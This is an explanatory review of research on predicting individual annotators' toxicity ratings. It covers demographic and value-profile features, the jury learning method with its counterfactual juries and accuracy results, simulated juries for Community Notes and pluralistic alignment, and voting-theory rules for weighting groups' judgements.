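Fleisig and colleagues found that demographics and survey answers helped a great deal and IDs did harm, while Orlikowski and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The most likely reason for Fleisig and colleagues' result is that almost every annotator had a unique combination of answers. According to a footnote in their paper, fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator. The researchers also split the data by comment, putting 97,620 of 107,620 comments in the training set, so an annotator who had rated 20 comments would typically have had about 18 of them there. The model may therefore have used the answers to identify individual annotators whose ratings it had been trained on. This is a problem for a method designed partly to protect privacy by avoiding IDs, because answers that single someone out can also help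 to re-identify them.

Even if recognizing people was valuable, the IDs probably failed to help because of their form. Fleisig and colleagues point out that an arbitrary code has no meaning for a language model, and their model was small. On the same dataset, adding IDs to demographics cut the error of the jury learning model, which learns a separate set of numbers for each ID, from 0.81 to 0.61. So the IDs contained plenty of information, which the much larger Llama model could use but the model in *When the Majority is Wrong* couldn't.

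Some of the 22% may also reflect real differences between kinds of people. The survey asked annotators for their views on toxic content, which are more relevant to the task than age or education. A model given only each annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem did as well as one given the full set of demographics, with an error of 0.79. On average, 31 annotators shared each possible combination of those three answers, too many for the answers to identify most people.

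I would trust that comparison more if the other results in the paper were less erratic.

A model given only the annotator's gender had an error of 1.0, compared with 0.88 for a model given no information about the annotator. An irrelevant feature shouldn't raise the error that much, so scores may vary between training runs by as much as the reported gains. Testing the model on people absent from its training data would help settle this. Until someone does, the 22% figure describes how well the model predicts the ratings of people whose other ratings it has mostly seen.

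Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that the 2023 group layers failed because each annotator's output had too few ratings to learn from and single features are too coarse. Their model converts each annotator's full combination of features into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists more similar for annotators who agree and less similar for those who disagree. On toxicity ratings, the model reached an F1 of 64.5 out of 100, compared with 54.3 for a model with one output per annotator. On hate speech, the scores were 72.5 and 60.8.

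This is good evidence that one output per annotator is a poor design when people supply only about 20 ratings each. It is weaker evidence about demographics, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on everyone's individual ratings without any annotator features. The profiles could also have identified individual annotators. All but one of the 2,316 people in the hate speech data appear in the training set. In the toxicity data, the published counts imply that about a third of the test annotators were new, but the reported score combines them with annotators seen in training.

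### Past ratings and value profiles

An ID is useless for a new annotator, but a developer can ask that person to rate a few items and put those ratings in the model's input. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares this with using demographics or "value profiles", which are short written descriptions of what a person cares about. An invented example is a profile of someone who tolerates crude jokes but objects to anything that sounds like a threat. One language model writes the profile from some of a person's ratings, and a second uses it to predict that person's ratings of other items.

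The researchers trained the model on half of the annotators and tested it on the other half, so every test prediction was about someone it had not seen in training. They measured how much each kind of information lowered the model's loss. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability to the rating a person chose when it has no information about them, and 60% when it has their profile. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it falls from 0.69 to 0.51, and the profile has supplied 0.18 units of usable information. Unlike F1, this measure registers a shift from 20% to 30% in the probability of the chosen rating.

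Past ratings generally gave the model the most information, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On the four largest datasets, the profiles preserved over 70% of the information the model could get from past ratings. Demographics mostly gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement, even though the toxicity data recorded 18 of them. The exception was a survey of Americans' political opinions, where party affiliation was highly informative. That fits the earlier finding that demographics and attitudes predict votes much better than they predict reactions to a tweet.

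Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into clusters, each with one shared profile. For the DICES safety ratings, two clusters kept 60% of the usable information, and eight did about as well as giving everyone their own profile. The clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. People evidently fall into groups on some tasks, but those groups don't closely match age, race or gender. On the toxicity ratings and a large set of moral judgements, the clusters kept much less information, so either those disagreements have more dimensions or the method missed the right groups.

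The person described in a written profile can read it and object. But people's ratings are still needed, because the models inferred the profiles from them. A few well-chosen ratings may be enough. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used Reddit users' past comments to predict their verdicts on social norms. Five comments similar to the case at hand worked better than many or all of a user's posts, and better than any category of personal information the users had disclosed. Demographics were the most useful of those categories.

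### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement in which researchers tested many of these ideas side by side. Fifteen teams predicted either each item's label distribution or each annotator's rating. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the error in predicting individual annotators' ratings for two of the teams and for a baseline that always guesses the most common rating. Zero is perfect, but the error measure differs between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

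| Task | Annotators | Most common rating | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Same meaning | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| One sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL won overall on both kinds of prediction. The team trained a large language model on the task and then put as many of the annotator's past ratings as possible into the input. When the team removed parts of the system, they found that the past ratings were decisive and demographics had a negligible effect. The runner-up also relied on past ratings, using ten per annotator.

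Other teams disagreed about demographics. One found that nationality and ethnicity improved a smaller model. The twinhter team found that background information helped more on the datasets with few annotators. This would make sense if profiles work as IDs, because age, gender, nationality and education are probably enough to tell four people apart. Those two datasets also included the annotators' written explanations of their choices. The three best systems used these explanations, so their low errors don't show how well a model can do with ratings alone.

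The irony results are less encouraging. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual ratings wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. The dataset has about 186 ratings per annotator and up to nine facts about each person, so a lack of ratings or demographic information doesn't obviously explain the weak results.

Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in its training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition therefore did not test whether the systems could predict new people's ratings, which a deployed system would often have to do. The workshop that hosted the competition met again in May 2026, according to NLPerspectives' *5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2026), but the competition does not seem to have run again that year.

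## Jury learning: choosing whose predicted ratings decide

A model that predicts every annotator's rating gives a platform thousands of predictions for each comment, which the platform must turn into one decision. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the platform's owner chooses whose predicted ratings count. The owner might ask for a jury of six men and six women, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian annotators, and the system estimates what that jury would decide about each comment.

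Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), an article about the method, gives the example of a parenting forum whose moderator might want a jury that is half women and includes eight parents, with a range of races, religions and levels of education. To train an ordinary classifier to reflect such people's judgements, the moderator would have to hire them to rate thousands of comments. Few forums can afford that, and many moderators wouldn't know they needed to, because aggregated labels don't show whether parents disagree with everyone else. Jury learning can reuse one dataset for many communities if it keeps each annotator's ratings separate and records the features their moderators care about.

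### From a comment to a verdict

The system must first predict each annotator's rating. Gordon and colleagues treat this as similar to recommending films, where a streaming service predicts how much a viewer will like a film from that viewer's past ratings and those of people with similar tastes. Toxicity is harder to predict because nobody has rated the new comment yet, so the model has to rely on the comment's text.

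The model represents the comment, the annotator and each of the annotator's groups as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that training adjusts. The comment's embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets. Each annotator and each group has an embedding of 32 numbers. A group's embedding draws on the ratings of all its members, which helps when an annotator has rated only 20 comments. The annotator's embedding captures how that person differs from the rest of their groups.

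The model joins these lists and feeds them into a Deep & Cross Network, a design borrowed from recommender systems. Its "cross" layers multiply numbers from different lists, so an insult about religion can raise the predicted rating a lot for one annotator and hardly at all for another. If the model only added separate effects for the insult and the annotator, the insult would raise everyone's rating by the same amount. The "deep" part, a conventional neural network, picks up less regular patterns. The output is a predicted rating from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

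The system then assembles a jury:

1. The owner describes who should fill each of twelve seats. A description can be as broad as "woman" or as narrow as "Black LGBTQ+ woman", and the owner can also pick a particular annotator.
2. For each seat, the system randomly draws an annotator who fits the description.
3. It predicts the twelve jurors' ratings and averages them. The threshold for calling the comment toxic is an average of 1, which means "slightly toxic".
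4. It repeats the draw until it has 100 juries. The median of their averages is the verdict.

Only annotators in the dataset can serve as jurors. If too few of them fit a description, the interface rejects it and advises the owner to collect more data. This restriction most affects the small groups that the method is meant to help. The US part of DICES, for example, had only ten Indigenous annotators, too few to fill a twelve-seat jury. Adding new people's demographic features to the dataset wouldn't solve this, because models predict a new person's ratings poorly until they have some of that person's ratings.

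Taking the median protects the verdict from a few jurors whose ratings the model predicts badly. It doesn't help if the model is wrong about most jurors in the same direction, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. Using the median also makes individual jurors matter less than the word "jury" suggests. If many annotators fit each description, the median of 100 juries will usually be close to the average of the groups' mean predictions, weighted by each group's number of seats, so an owner who fills seats by group is mostly deciding how much weight each group gets.

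The 100 juries also provide a measure of uncertainty. If 85 call a comment toxic and 15 don't, the verdict depends somewhat on which members of each group were drawn. But the 85% isn't the probability that a real jury would agree, because all 100 juries could share the same error. Predicted ratings also vary less than real ones, because the training favours each person's typical response and leaves out their inconsistencies. Simulated juries will tend to agree with one another more than real juries would.

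These jurors also never talk to one another. Gordon and colleagues say they borrow only two features of real juries: a decision by a group and some process for selecting its members. They leave out deliberation, which can help a group notice its mistakes but can push it towards extremes.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that courts tell jurors to apply the law and set aside their own preferences, so that any competent jury would reach the same verdict. Jury learning instead assumes that the verdict should depend on who is on the jury, which makes it more like a weighted opinion poll. It therefore suits a community that wants to know what its members find toxic more than it suits a platform that wants its filter to apply a written policy.

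### Juries that change with the topic

The owner can also let the jury's composition depend on the comment. In one example from the paper, six seats stay the same and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo", or to Black annotators if it contains "#blm". In another, the owner of a news-sharing site and its users agree to reserve four seats for the group an article concerns, based on the section where it was posted.

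Varying the jury's composition by comment makes sense if groups disagree mainly about comments that concern them. The study by Goyal and colleagues gives some support for this, since its annotator pools barely differed on average but did differ on particular comments, often about identity. Giving every jury the same number of extra Black jurors would change verdicts little on average and might still miss the comments where those jurors' judgement matters most.

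Comments about women are hard to recognize automatically. Most don't contain "#metoo", and some comments that do are about something else. Gordon and colleagues suggest using software to sort comments by topic instead, but that introduces another source of error. For example, Fleisig and colleagues' model for identifying a comment's targets often failed to name exactly the right groups. A mistake like this would give half the jury seats to the wrong people, and no one could detect it from the verdict alone.

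### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

If the system removes someone's comment, that person might ask whether a slightly different jury would have kept it. The system can search for the most similar jury that reaches the opposite verdict. Gordon and colleagues call this jury a *counterfactual jury*.

Suppose there are *K* groups. Group *k* has *p*ₖ seats and a predicted score of *s*ₖ. The jury's score is the average over its twelve seats:

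*v*ₚ = (Σₖ *p*ₖ*s*ₖ) / 12

If the current jury scores 1 or less, the search looks for new seat numbers *p*\*ₖ that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *p*\*ₖ)²

The new seat counts must be non-negative whole numbers that add up to 12 and give a score above 1. To reverse a "toxic" verdict, the score must be 1 or less instead.

For example, suppose the first group has a predicted score of 1.3 for a comment and the second has 0.6. A jury with six members of each scores (6 × 1.3 + 6 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.95, which is below 1, so the comment stays up. Moving one seat from the second group to the first raises the score to (7 × 1.3 + 5 × 0.6) / 12 = 1.008, and the comment comes down. The sum of squares for this change is 1² + 1² = 2, the smallest possible for any change. If the groups' scores were 0.9 and 0.6, no jury drawn from the two could reach 1, and the owner would know that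 the verdict doesn't depend on how the seats are divided between them.

Minimizing the sum of squares doesn't always minimize the number of changed seats. Moving two seats from one group to another gives a sum of 2² + 2² = 8. Moving one seat within each of three separate pairs of groups gives only 6, because each of the six groups gains or loses just one. The search can therefore return a jury with three changed seats when two would have been enough. That may be reasonable if the owner wants to preserve the overall balance, but most people wouldn't call it the smallest change.

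### How accurate the predicted juries are

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on the toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 social media comments, with five people rating each comment. If every rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time. Gordon and colleagues kept 5,000 comments out of training and compared the model's predictions for them with 24,545 real ratings.

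An ordinary BERTweet classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, had an average error of 0.90 on individual ratings. The error fell to 0.81 for a version of jury learning that was given the annotators' groups but not their identities, and to 0.61 for the full version. About two thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. Some of that improvement probably came just from accounting for how severely each person rates. The paper cites earlier work in which adding a fixed correction for each annotator made an ordinary toxicity model much more accurate, but it doesn't compare jury learning with that simpler method.

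The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whom the ordinary model predicted worst:

| Annotators | Error of the ordinary model | Error of jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The ordinary model's error was 35% higher for Black annotators than for Asian annotators, and jury learning reduced that difference to about 5%. This is good evidence against the worry that a recommender system would make small groups resemble large ones. But an average for a whole racial group can hide people whose ratings the model predicts badly, and the researchers say they couldn't examine every combination of features.

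Accurate verdicts matter more than accurate individual predictions, but they are harder to test because no comment in the data had twelve ratings. The researchers instead used 550 comments with ten ratings each and treated each comment's ten raters as a jury. They compared the average of the jury's real ratings with the average of its predicted ratings. The error was 0.27 for jury learning and 0.41 for the ordinary model. Jury learning did better even though nobody had chosen these jurors to be unusual, because a group of only ten can differ noticeably from the average annotator.

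The verdict's error is smaller than the error for individual jurors because some mistakes cancel. If the mistakes were independent, averaging ten predictions would reduce an error of 0.61 to about 0.2. The actual error of 0.27 suggests that the model is often wrong about several jurors in the same direction, although these 550 comments may also differ from the rest of the test set. Drawing more juries wouldn't correct errors that the jurors share.

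The error is also large compared with the effect of a single seat. In the example above, moving one seat changed the score by 0.058, less than a quarter of the average error. The search correctly finds which predicted jury would reverse the verdict, but a real jury with the original six-six split could easily have scored above 1. The predictions are too inaccurate to settle a verdict that one seat can reverse, so a platform could send such comments to a human moderator.

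### What moderators chose

To see how people would use the method, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, 17 of whom worked on Discord, to design a jury for an imaginary social network. Each moderator saw a sample of comments and then filled twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The analysis covers 16 juries, leaving out those of two moderators who used "other" to mean "anyone".

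The moderators' juries differed greatly from the dataset's annotators, who were 74% white. Non-white jurors had 2.9 times their share of the dataset, or about nine of the twelve seats, and non-binary jurors had 31.5 times their tiny share of the dataset. When asked for their reasons, 13 of the 16 moderators mentioned diversity, fairness or equal representation, and ten said they prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. To explain why some groups got more say, seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge and six mentioned marginalization or past harm.

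The form may have encouraged this. It offered seven racial categories, only one of which was white, so a moderator who spread the seats evenly would have given white jurors one or two seats. An even split doesn't match the makeup of most communities, though it may be a sensible way to make sure everyone is heard. All the moderators were under 35, and none had to defend their choice to actual users.

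On average, the moderators' juries reached a different verdict from the ordinary classifier on 13.6% of comments. It isn't clear how much of this difference came from the choice of jurors. The ordinary classifier is a different and less accurate model, so some verdicts would have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset's mix of annotators. Running jury learning with such a jury would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

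The changed verdicts were mostly on disputed comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% of the time about the others. This difference is partly expected, because comments near the threshold tend to divide annotators, and a small change in rating can move them across it. Still, it suggests that choosing a jury won't overturn many decisions on which nearly everyone agrees. The study didn't test whether the communities these moderators run would have preferred the new verdicts.

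### Control, blame and privacy

An owner can also choose a jury for the verdicts it will produce. Six moderators expected their jury to label more comments toxic. Three said they had based a group's influence partly on whether its members were likely to recognize content that others would find toxic. These moderators seem to have meant well, but a company that wanted to keep profitable, abusive posts could use the same controls. It could even use the search for a counterfactual jury to find out which seats to change.

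Gordon and colleagues write that an owner who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and they don't claim that jury learning guarantees fair outcomes. They argue that ordinary training already favours some people's views, and that it is better to make the choice openly. They recommend that organizations publish the composition of their juries and let the public try alternatives. They compare this to a Batson challenge, in which a party to a US court case objects that the other side removed a juror for an improper reason, such as race.

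The comparison is limited because a judge can overturn the removal of a juror after a Batson challenge, while a platform's users can object to its jury but usually can't change it. Publishing the jury is still better than not knowing who the annotators were, as with Perspective API. It would at least let outsiders check whether a company had changed its jury just before a controversial decision.

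A platform could also deflect blame for an unpopular removal by presenting it as the decision of a diverse panel. The paper's answer is that the organization using a classifier remains responsible for what the classifier does. That seems right, especially since the jurors never saw the comment and can't explain or defend the verdict. The paper leaves open who should control the jury, which comments should go to it, and what happens if a human moderator disagrees with its verdict.

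Openness also conflicts with the annotators' privacy. A jury can include LGBTQ people only if the dataset records who is LGBTQ, and an attacker may be able to match such records with other data to identify the annotators. In the toxicity dataset, few annotators share the same full set of demographic and survey answers, so removing names gives limited protection. The jury learning interface displays each juror's recorded background and past ratings. A platform that followed the advice to publish the interface would make these details easier to misuse unless it removed them first.

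Gordon and colleagues call this an open problem. They suggest warning annotators that others may be able to recover their personal details, and using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. The noise would probably do the most damage to predictions for people with unusual profiles or opinions, whom jury learning is meant to represent. A platform could reduce the risk by publishing only the number of seats per group and hiding the individual jurors, but outsiders would then be less able to check how well the system predicts their ratings.

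### A test on five datasets

The original jury learning paper used one dataset and one task. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) compared jury learning with several other annotator models on five datasets: the offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN, the safety ratings from DICES, the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues had used, and a new set of ratings of how well doctors communicate with patients. Their own model, DEM-MoE, sends each prediction through two or three of several small networks, and the annotator's demographic features help determine which ones.

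Jury learning was often among the second-best methods at predicting individual ratings. It did much worse on the toxicity data, even though it had originally performed well there. One likely reason is that only 40% of the annotators overlapped between training and test data in that experiment, compared with at least 85% on the other tasks. Jury learning gets most of its advantage from modelling individual annotators, and this version gave the same default embedding to every annotator who wasn't in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because DEM-MoE treated new annotators the same way and had the lowest error in every demographic group. The experiment also used a different language model from the original to process the text, so it wasn't an exact replication.

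The result is less worrying for a jury's verdict, which is an average of predicted ratings. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each text, the best methods performed about equally well on toxicity.

They also asked language models to produce ratings as annotators with particular demographic profiles, which could in principle fill jury seats for groups with too few people in a dataset. The best of four models, Llama 3.3 70B, had an average error of 0.93 on toxicity, compared with 1.05 for always guessing the dataset's average rating. On politeness, its error of 0.93 was worse than the 0.85 from guessing the average. Adding artificial ratings to the training data helped DEM-MoE on offensiveness and safety, but not on doctors' communication. Randomly chosen profiles also helped more than profiles selected to add different views, so the gain may have come more from extra training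 data than from the missing perspectives. The researchers advise against using such ratings in place of people's judgements.

### Juries that choose what an AI writes

Later systems use simulated juries to choose between texts as well as to classify them. Of these, *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) has the best evidence from real people. It is a proposal for Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, where volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, and most posts with proposed notes never get one that passes. *Supernotes* uses a language model to combine the existing notes on a post into 100 candidates, and a simulated jury to pick the best.

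Each juror simulates a real volunteer. The system describes the volunteer with two numbers estimated from their past ratings, one for how readily they call notes helpful and one for their general viewpoint. A neural network trained on 2.1 million ratings combines these numbers with the post and the note to estimate the probability that the volunteer would choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The system draws volunteers at random and applies the Community Notes scoring rule to their predicted ratings. Minority views get their influence from this rule, which rewards agreement across viewpoints, and not from seats that an owner assigns to groups.

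De and colleagues picked each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities, which brought the jury's scores closer to the real ones than always using the most likely rating did. If a juror has a 60% chance of choosing "helpful", counting that juror as "helpful" every time makes the notes look too popular. Gordon and colleagues' juries use a single predicted score for each person, so they leave out this part of the uncertainty.

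On past posts, the simulated jury picked out, 70% of the time, the note that volunteers had rated most helpful, about twice as often as random guessing would. In a separate study, 42 people, split evenly between left and right, preferred the new notes to the best existing ones 75.2% of the time. This figure covers only posts where the jury had predicted that the new note would be better. The new notes could also draw on several existing notes, which would have helped them under any method of selection.

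A smaller follow-up gives a better idea of what the jury contributed. Twenty people compared the chosen notes with random candidates from the same language model and preferred the chosen ones 61.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. A few simple checks, such as rejecting broken links, may account for some of this preference, but they eliminated few candidates. The jury seems to have modestly improved notes that were already fairly good.

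X has since started using AI to write notes, but people still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 52% of the notes that volunteers approved in June 2026. It screens drafts with models trained on past ratings and note outcomes, then submits those that pass to the volunteers. The screening saves effort, since the system's notes used only 22% of all ratings. This arrangement avoids much of the argument about simulated jurors, because a wrong prediction can waste volunteers' time or lose a good draft, but no note appears without their approval.

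*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes using a jury to choose an AI assistant's answers. Each juror is a small reward model for one person. The system uses people's comparisons of answers to learn a few shared scoring functions and the weight each person gives to each function. The assistant writes several answers, every juror ranks them, and a vote picks the winner. Adding a juror requires only a new set of weights, and Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them.

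This makes it practical to replace jurors as opinions change. Gordon and colleagues' jurors keep the views they had when they rated the data, whereas Freedman keeps only jurors recruited in the last ω periods. If the population's values shift by at most δ per period, the error from outdated jurors is at most (ω − 1)δ/2. With yearly recruitment and a five-year window, for example, jurors' ratings are two years old on average, so the limit is 2δ. A longer window provides more jurors, and so a more reliable sample, but their views are older.

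The experiments use simulated jurors and a predefined scoring function for each of six moral qualities, such as care and respect for authority. Freedman gave jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries different moral priorities and asked them about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. On gender equality, each century's jury chose a different answer. A mixed jury's choice depended on the voting rule. Because the priorities were written by hand, the disagreement between centuries was built in. More informatively, the system recovered the jurors' preferences from their comparisons, ordering pairs of answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time. Real people are less consistent, and their preferences may fit the six moral qualities less well.

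*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) takes the topic-dependent jury further by choosing jurors separately for every question. An assistant asked about compulsory military service might have 1,000 simulated people available but time to consult only ten. The paper's algorithm picks ten whose answers should represent the whole pool, giving each sizeable group of people who want similar answers a share of the places. It represented the pool better than random selection did on political questions and requests for personal advice. The researchers could measure only how well the ten represented the other simulations, so the experiments don't show whether the ten represented the people being simulated.

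*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) generalizes the idea into a type of test called a "jury-pluralistic" benchmark, which estimates how much each juror would value an answer and combines the estimates using a rule that the developer has to state. The paper recommends checking the results with human annotators, which has not been done for either of the two 2026 proposals above.

### Juries with no annotators behind them

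Researchers now also use "jury" for groups of language models that don't represent anyone. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combines nine small models because they make different mistakes, and scores them against a single correct answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses several models to grade text and compares their grades with the average of three people's scores. These methods may produce more reliable grades, but they treat disagreement as error, and the second tries to match the kind of aggregated label that jury learning was designed to avoid.

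Other language-model juries do imitate people. In *CyberJurors* (2026), 17 simulated jurors decide disputes between buyers and sellers on a second-hand marketplace. Each has a name, age, gender, occupation and personality, and is told to let its background and biases affect its verdict. These jurors discuss the case with one another, which Gordon and colleagues' jurors can't do. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gives simulated jurors different backgrounds to test whether they show the same biases as human jurors in criminal trials.

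Such juries are much easier to assemble because they don't need a dataset of annotators. An owner can fill any seat by writing a description, however rare the combination of features, and no annotator's privacy is at risk. But researchers can test an invented juror only by comparing it with real people who fit the same description, whereas each juror in Gordon and colleagues' system stands for a particular person, so they can compare its predictions with the ratings that person gave.

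## Combining group judgements into one decision

Even if a model correctly predicts how several groups would judge a comment, the platform still has to decide whether to keep or remove it. In jury learning, the owner decides how many jury seats each group gets. The method provides no basis for choosing one allocation over another, but political philosophers and voting theorists have studied the same problem for much longer.

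Suppose a platform's users are 70% group A, 20% group B and 10% group C. A model predicts that 10% of group A, 70% of group B and 80% of group C would call a particular comment toxic. The comment is about group C, and the platform removes anything with a combined score above 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by population share | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.29 | Keep |
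| Equal seats for each group | (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.53 | Remove |
| Only the group the comment concerns | 0.8 | Remove |
| Five times the weight for people with relevant experience (here, everyone in B and C) | (0.07 + 5 × 0.14 + 5 × 0.08) / (0.7 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.53 | Remove |
| Best outcome for the least satisfied group | Keeping satisfies 20% of C; removing satisfies 10% of A | Keep |

The predictions are the same in every row, so the choice of rule alone decides whether the comment stays up.

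### Counting people or counting groups

Weighting by population share gives every user the same say. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call this property *anonymity*, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. But a small group can lose every time. Even if everyone in groups B and C called the comment toxic, the score would only reach 0.37, because group A has enough weight to outvote them both.

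Equal weights seem fair mainly when people have similar stakes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, draw on Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who argue that equal power is disrespectful when it lets people with little at stake overrule people with a lot. Population weighting is therefore a reasonable default for a comment about traffic or the weather, but harder to defend for a comment that attacks a tenth of the users. The owner also has to say which population counts, since a forum's members, its readers and the country's residents will include different shares of each group.

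Giving each group equal seats prevents the largest group from deciding everything, and many of the moderators who designed juries leaned toward doing so. Conitzer and colleagues also favour varied input because a more diverse group is less likely to miss something important. The thousandth person from group A probably adds little that the first hundred didn't say. But if the seats are also votes, each person in group C counts seven times as much as each person in group A.

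The result also depends on how the owner divides people into groups. If group A becomes two groups with identical views, the equal-seats score falls from 0.53 to 0.43 and the comment stays up. An owner could therefore get either verdict by splitting or merging groups. Fixing and publishing the list of groups before any comments arrive makes this harder, though no list is neutral. Under equal seats, this verdict is also sensitive to prediction errors. If the true figure for group C were 0.65 instead of 0.8, the comment would stay up.

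### More weight for those the comment concerns

The idea behind this rule, as Fung and Gray (2024) state it in *The All-Affected Principle*, is that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Fleisig and colleagues apply similar reasoning to hate speech. They argue that members of the targeted group are well placed to judge whether a statement is harmful, because it affects them most and they probably have the most relevant experience. These reasons don't always apply together. For example, a person who has just joined a persecuted religion is affected by attacks on it but may have little experience of them.

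The principle determines who should have a say, but not how much. Angell and Huseby argue that a person's weight should be proportional to how much the decision affects them, compared with everyone else. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals pass if votes are proportional, but fail if votes are equal, so that everyone loses what they cared about most.

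The same thing could happen with three comments that each attack a different group. Under population weighting, a group could be outvoted on the comment about itself while helping to decide the other two. Goyal and colleagues found that annotator pools differed in both directions on particular comments, which suggests that the problem isn't purely hypothetical.

Proportional weights don't justify letting group C decide alone, though. The comment's author and people who wanted to read it lose something if the platform removes it. Suppose the decision affects each member of group C *k* times as much as anyone else. The score is then (0.07 + 0.14 + 0.08*k*) / (0.9 + 0.1*k*), which exceeds 0.5 only if *k* is greater than 8. A value that high seems plausible for a threat and much less so for a clumsy joke.

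A longstanding objection to the all-affected principle is that it has no natural stopping point. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues that it covers everyone whom a decision might possibly affect, which is nearly everybody. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that an ideal democracy could have no limit on who gets a vote. Proportional weights make this less of a problem for a platform, because someone whom a comment barely affects would get almost no weight. But the platform then has to measure how much each comment affects each person. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting this information could be difficult and intrusive.

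Another objection is that often-attacked groups would end up with more influence overall. A rival proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca avoids this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. On a platform, however, a group that faces a thousand hostile comments a day would have far less say over each one than a group that faces ten. Angell and Huseby reply that the purpose of a vote is to give people some control over their own lives, and that equalizing voting power for its own sake doesn't serve that purpose. That reply seems stronger for platforms than for national politics, since the group didn't choose to be the subject of so many comments.

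The rule is hardest to apply when a comment sets two groups against each other, for example by claiming that members of one group harm members of another. Fleisig and colleagues say their approach may have trouble with such comments. Both groups have a stake, and they may want opposite decisions.

Some moderators who designed juries gave marginalized groups more seats to make up for past harm. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly defend giving more weight in elections to people who are worse off than justice requires. Angell and Huseby object that someone slightly disadvantaged but barely affected by a decision could then outweigh someone whose life plans depend on it. They add that extra votes may not help disadvantaged people, because they may vote for policies that make them worse off. A jury's owner can check how each group would vote before allotting the seats, but this also makes it easy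 to allot them to get the verdict the owner wants.

### More weight for relevant experience

Some people may judge more accurately because of their experience. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on gang-related tweets in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgements than annotators without that background. Conitzer and colleagues accept that developers might have reason to give experienced annotators more weight, even though this violates anonymity.

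According to voting theory, if a question has a right answer and voters make independent errors, the most accurate weighted vote gives a voter who is right with probability *p* a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, about five times the 0.41 given to someone who is right 60% of the time. In the example, giving everyone in groups B and C a weight of just over four would be enough to remove the comment.

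But the formula needs a way to determine who was right, so it suits a question such as whether a phrase is a coded threat, but not whether a joke goes too far. Group membership is also a poor substitute for experience, for the same reason that a group's average is a poor guide to what one member thinks. It would be better to ask annotators whether toxic comments have targeted them.

More experience won't necessarily lead to more removals. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study by Waseem in which less experienced annotators were more likely to label items as hate speech, and Kumar and colleagues found something similar among people who often saw others targeted. Experienced people may be better at recognizing harmless uses of a word, or they may just be used to abuse. An owner has to know which explanation applies before deciding how much experienced people's judgement should count.

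### Protecting the group that would object most

The last rule in the table chooses the option that leaves the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. In the example, this doesn't favour the smallest group, though people often expect it to. Keeping the comment satisfies only 20% of group C, but removing it satisfies only 10% of group A, so the comment stays up.

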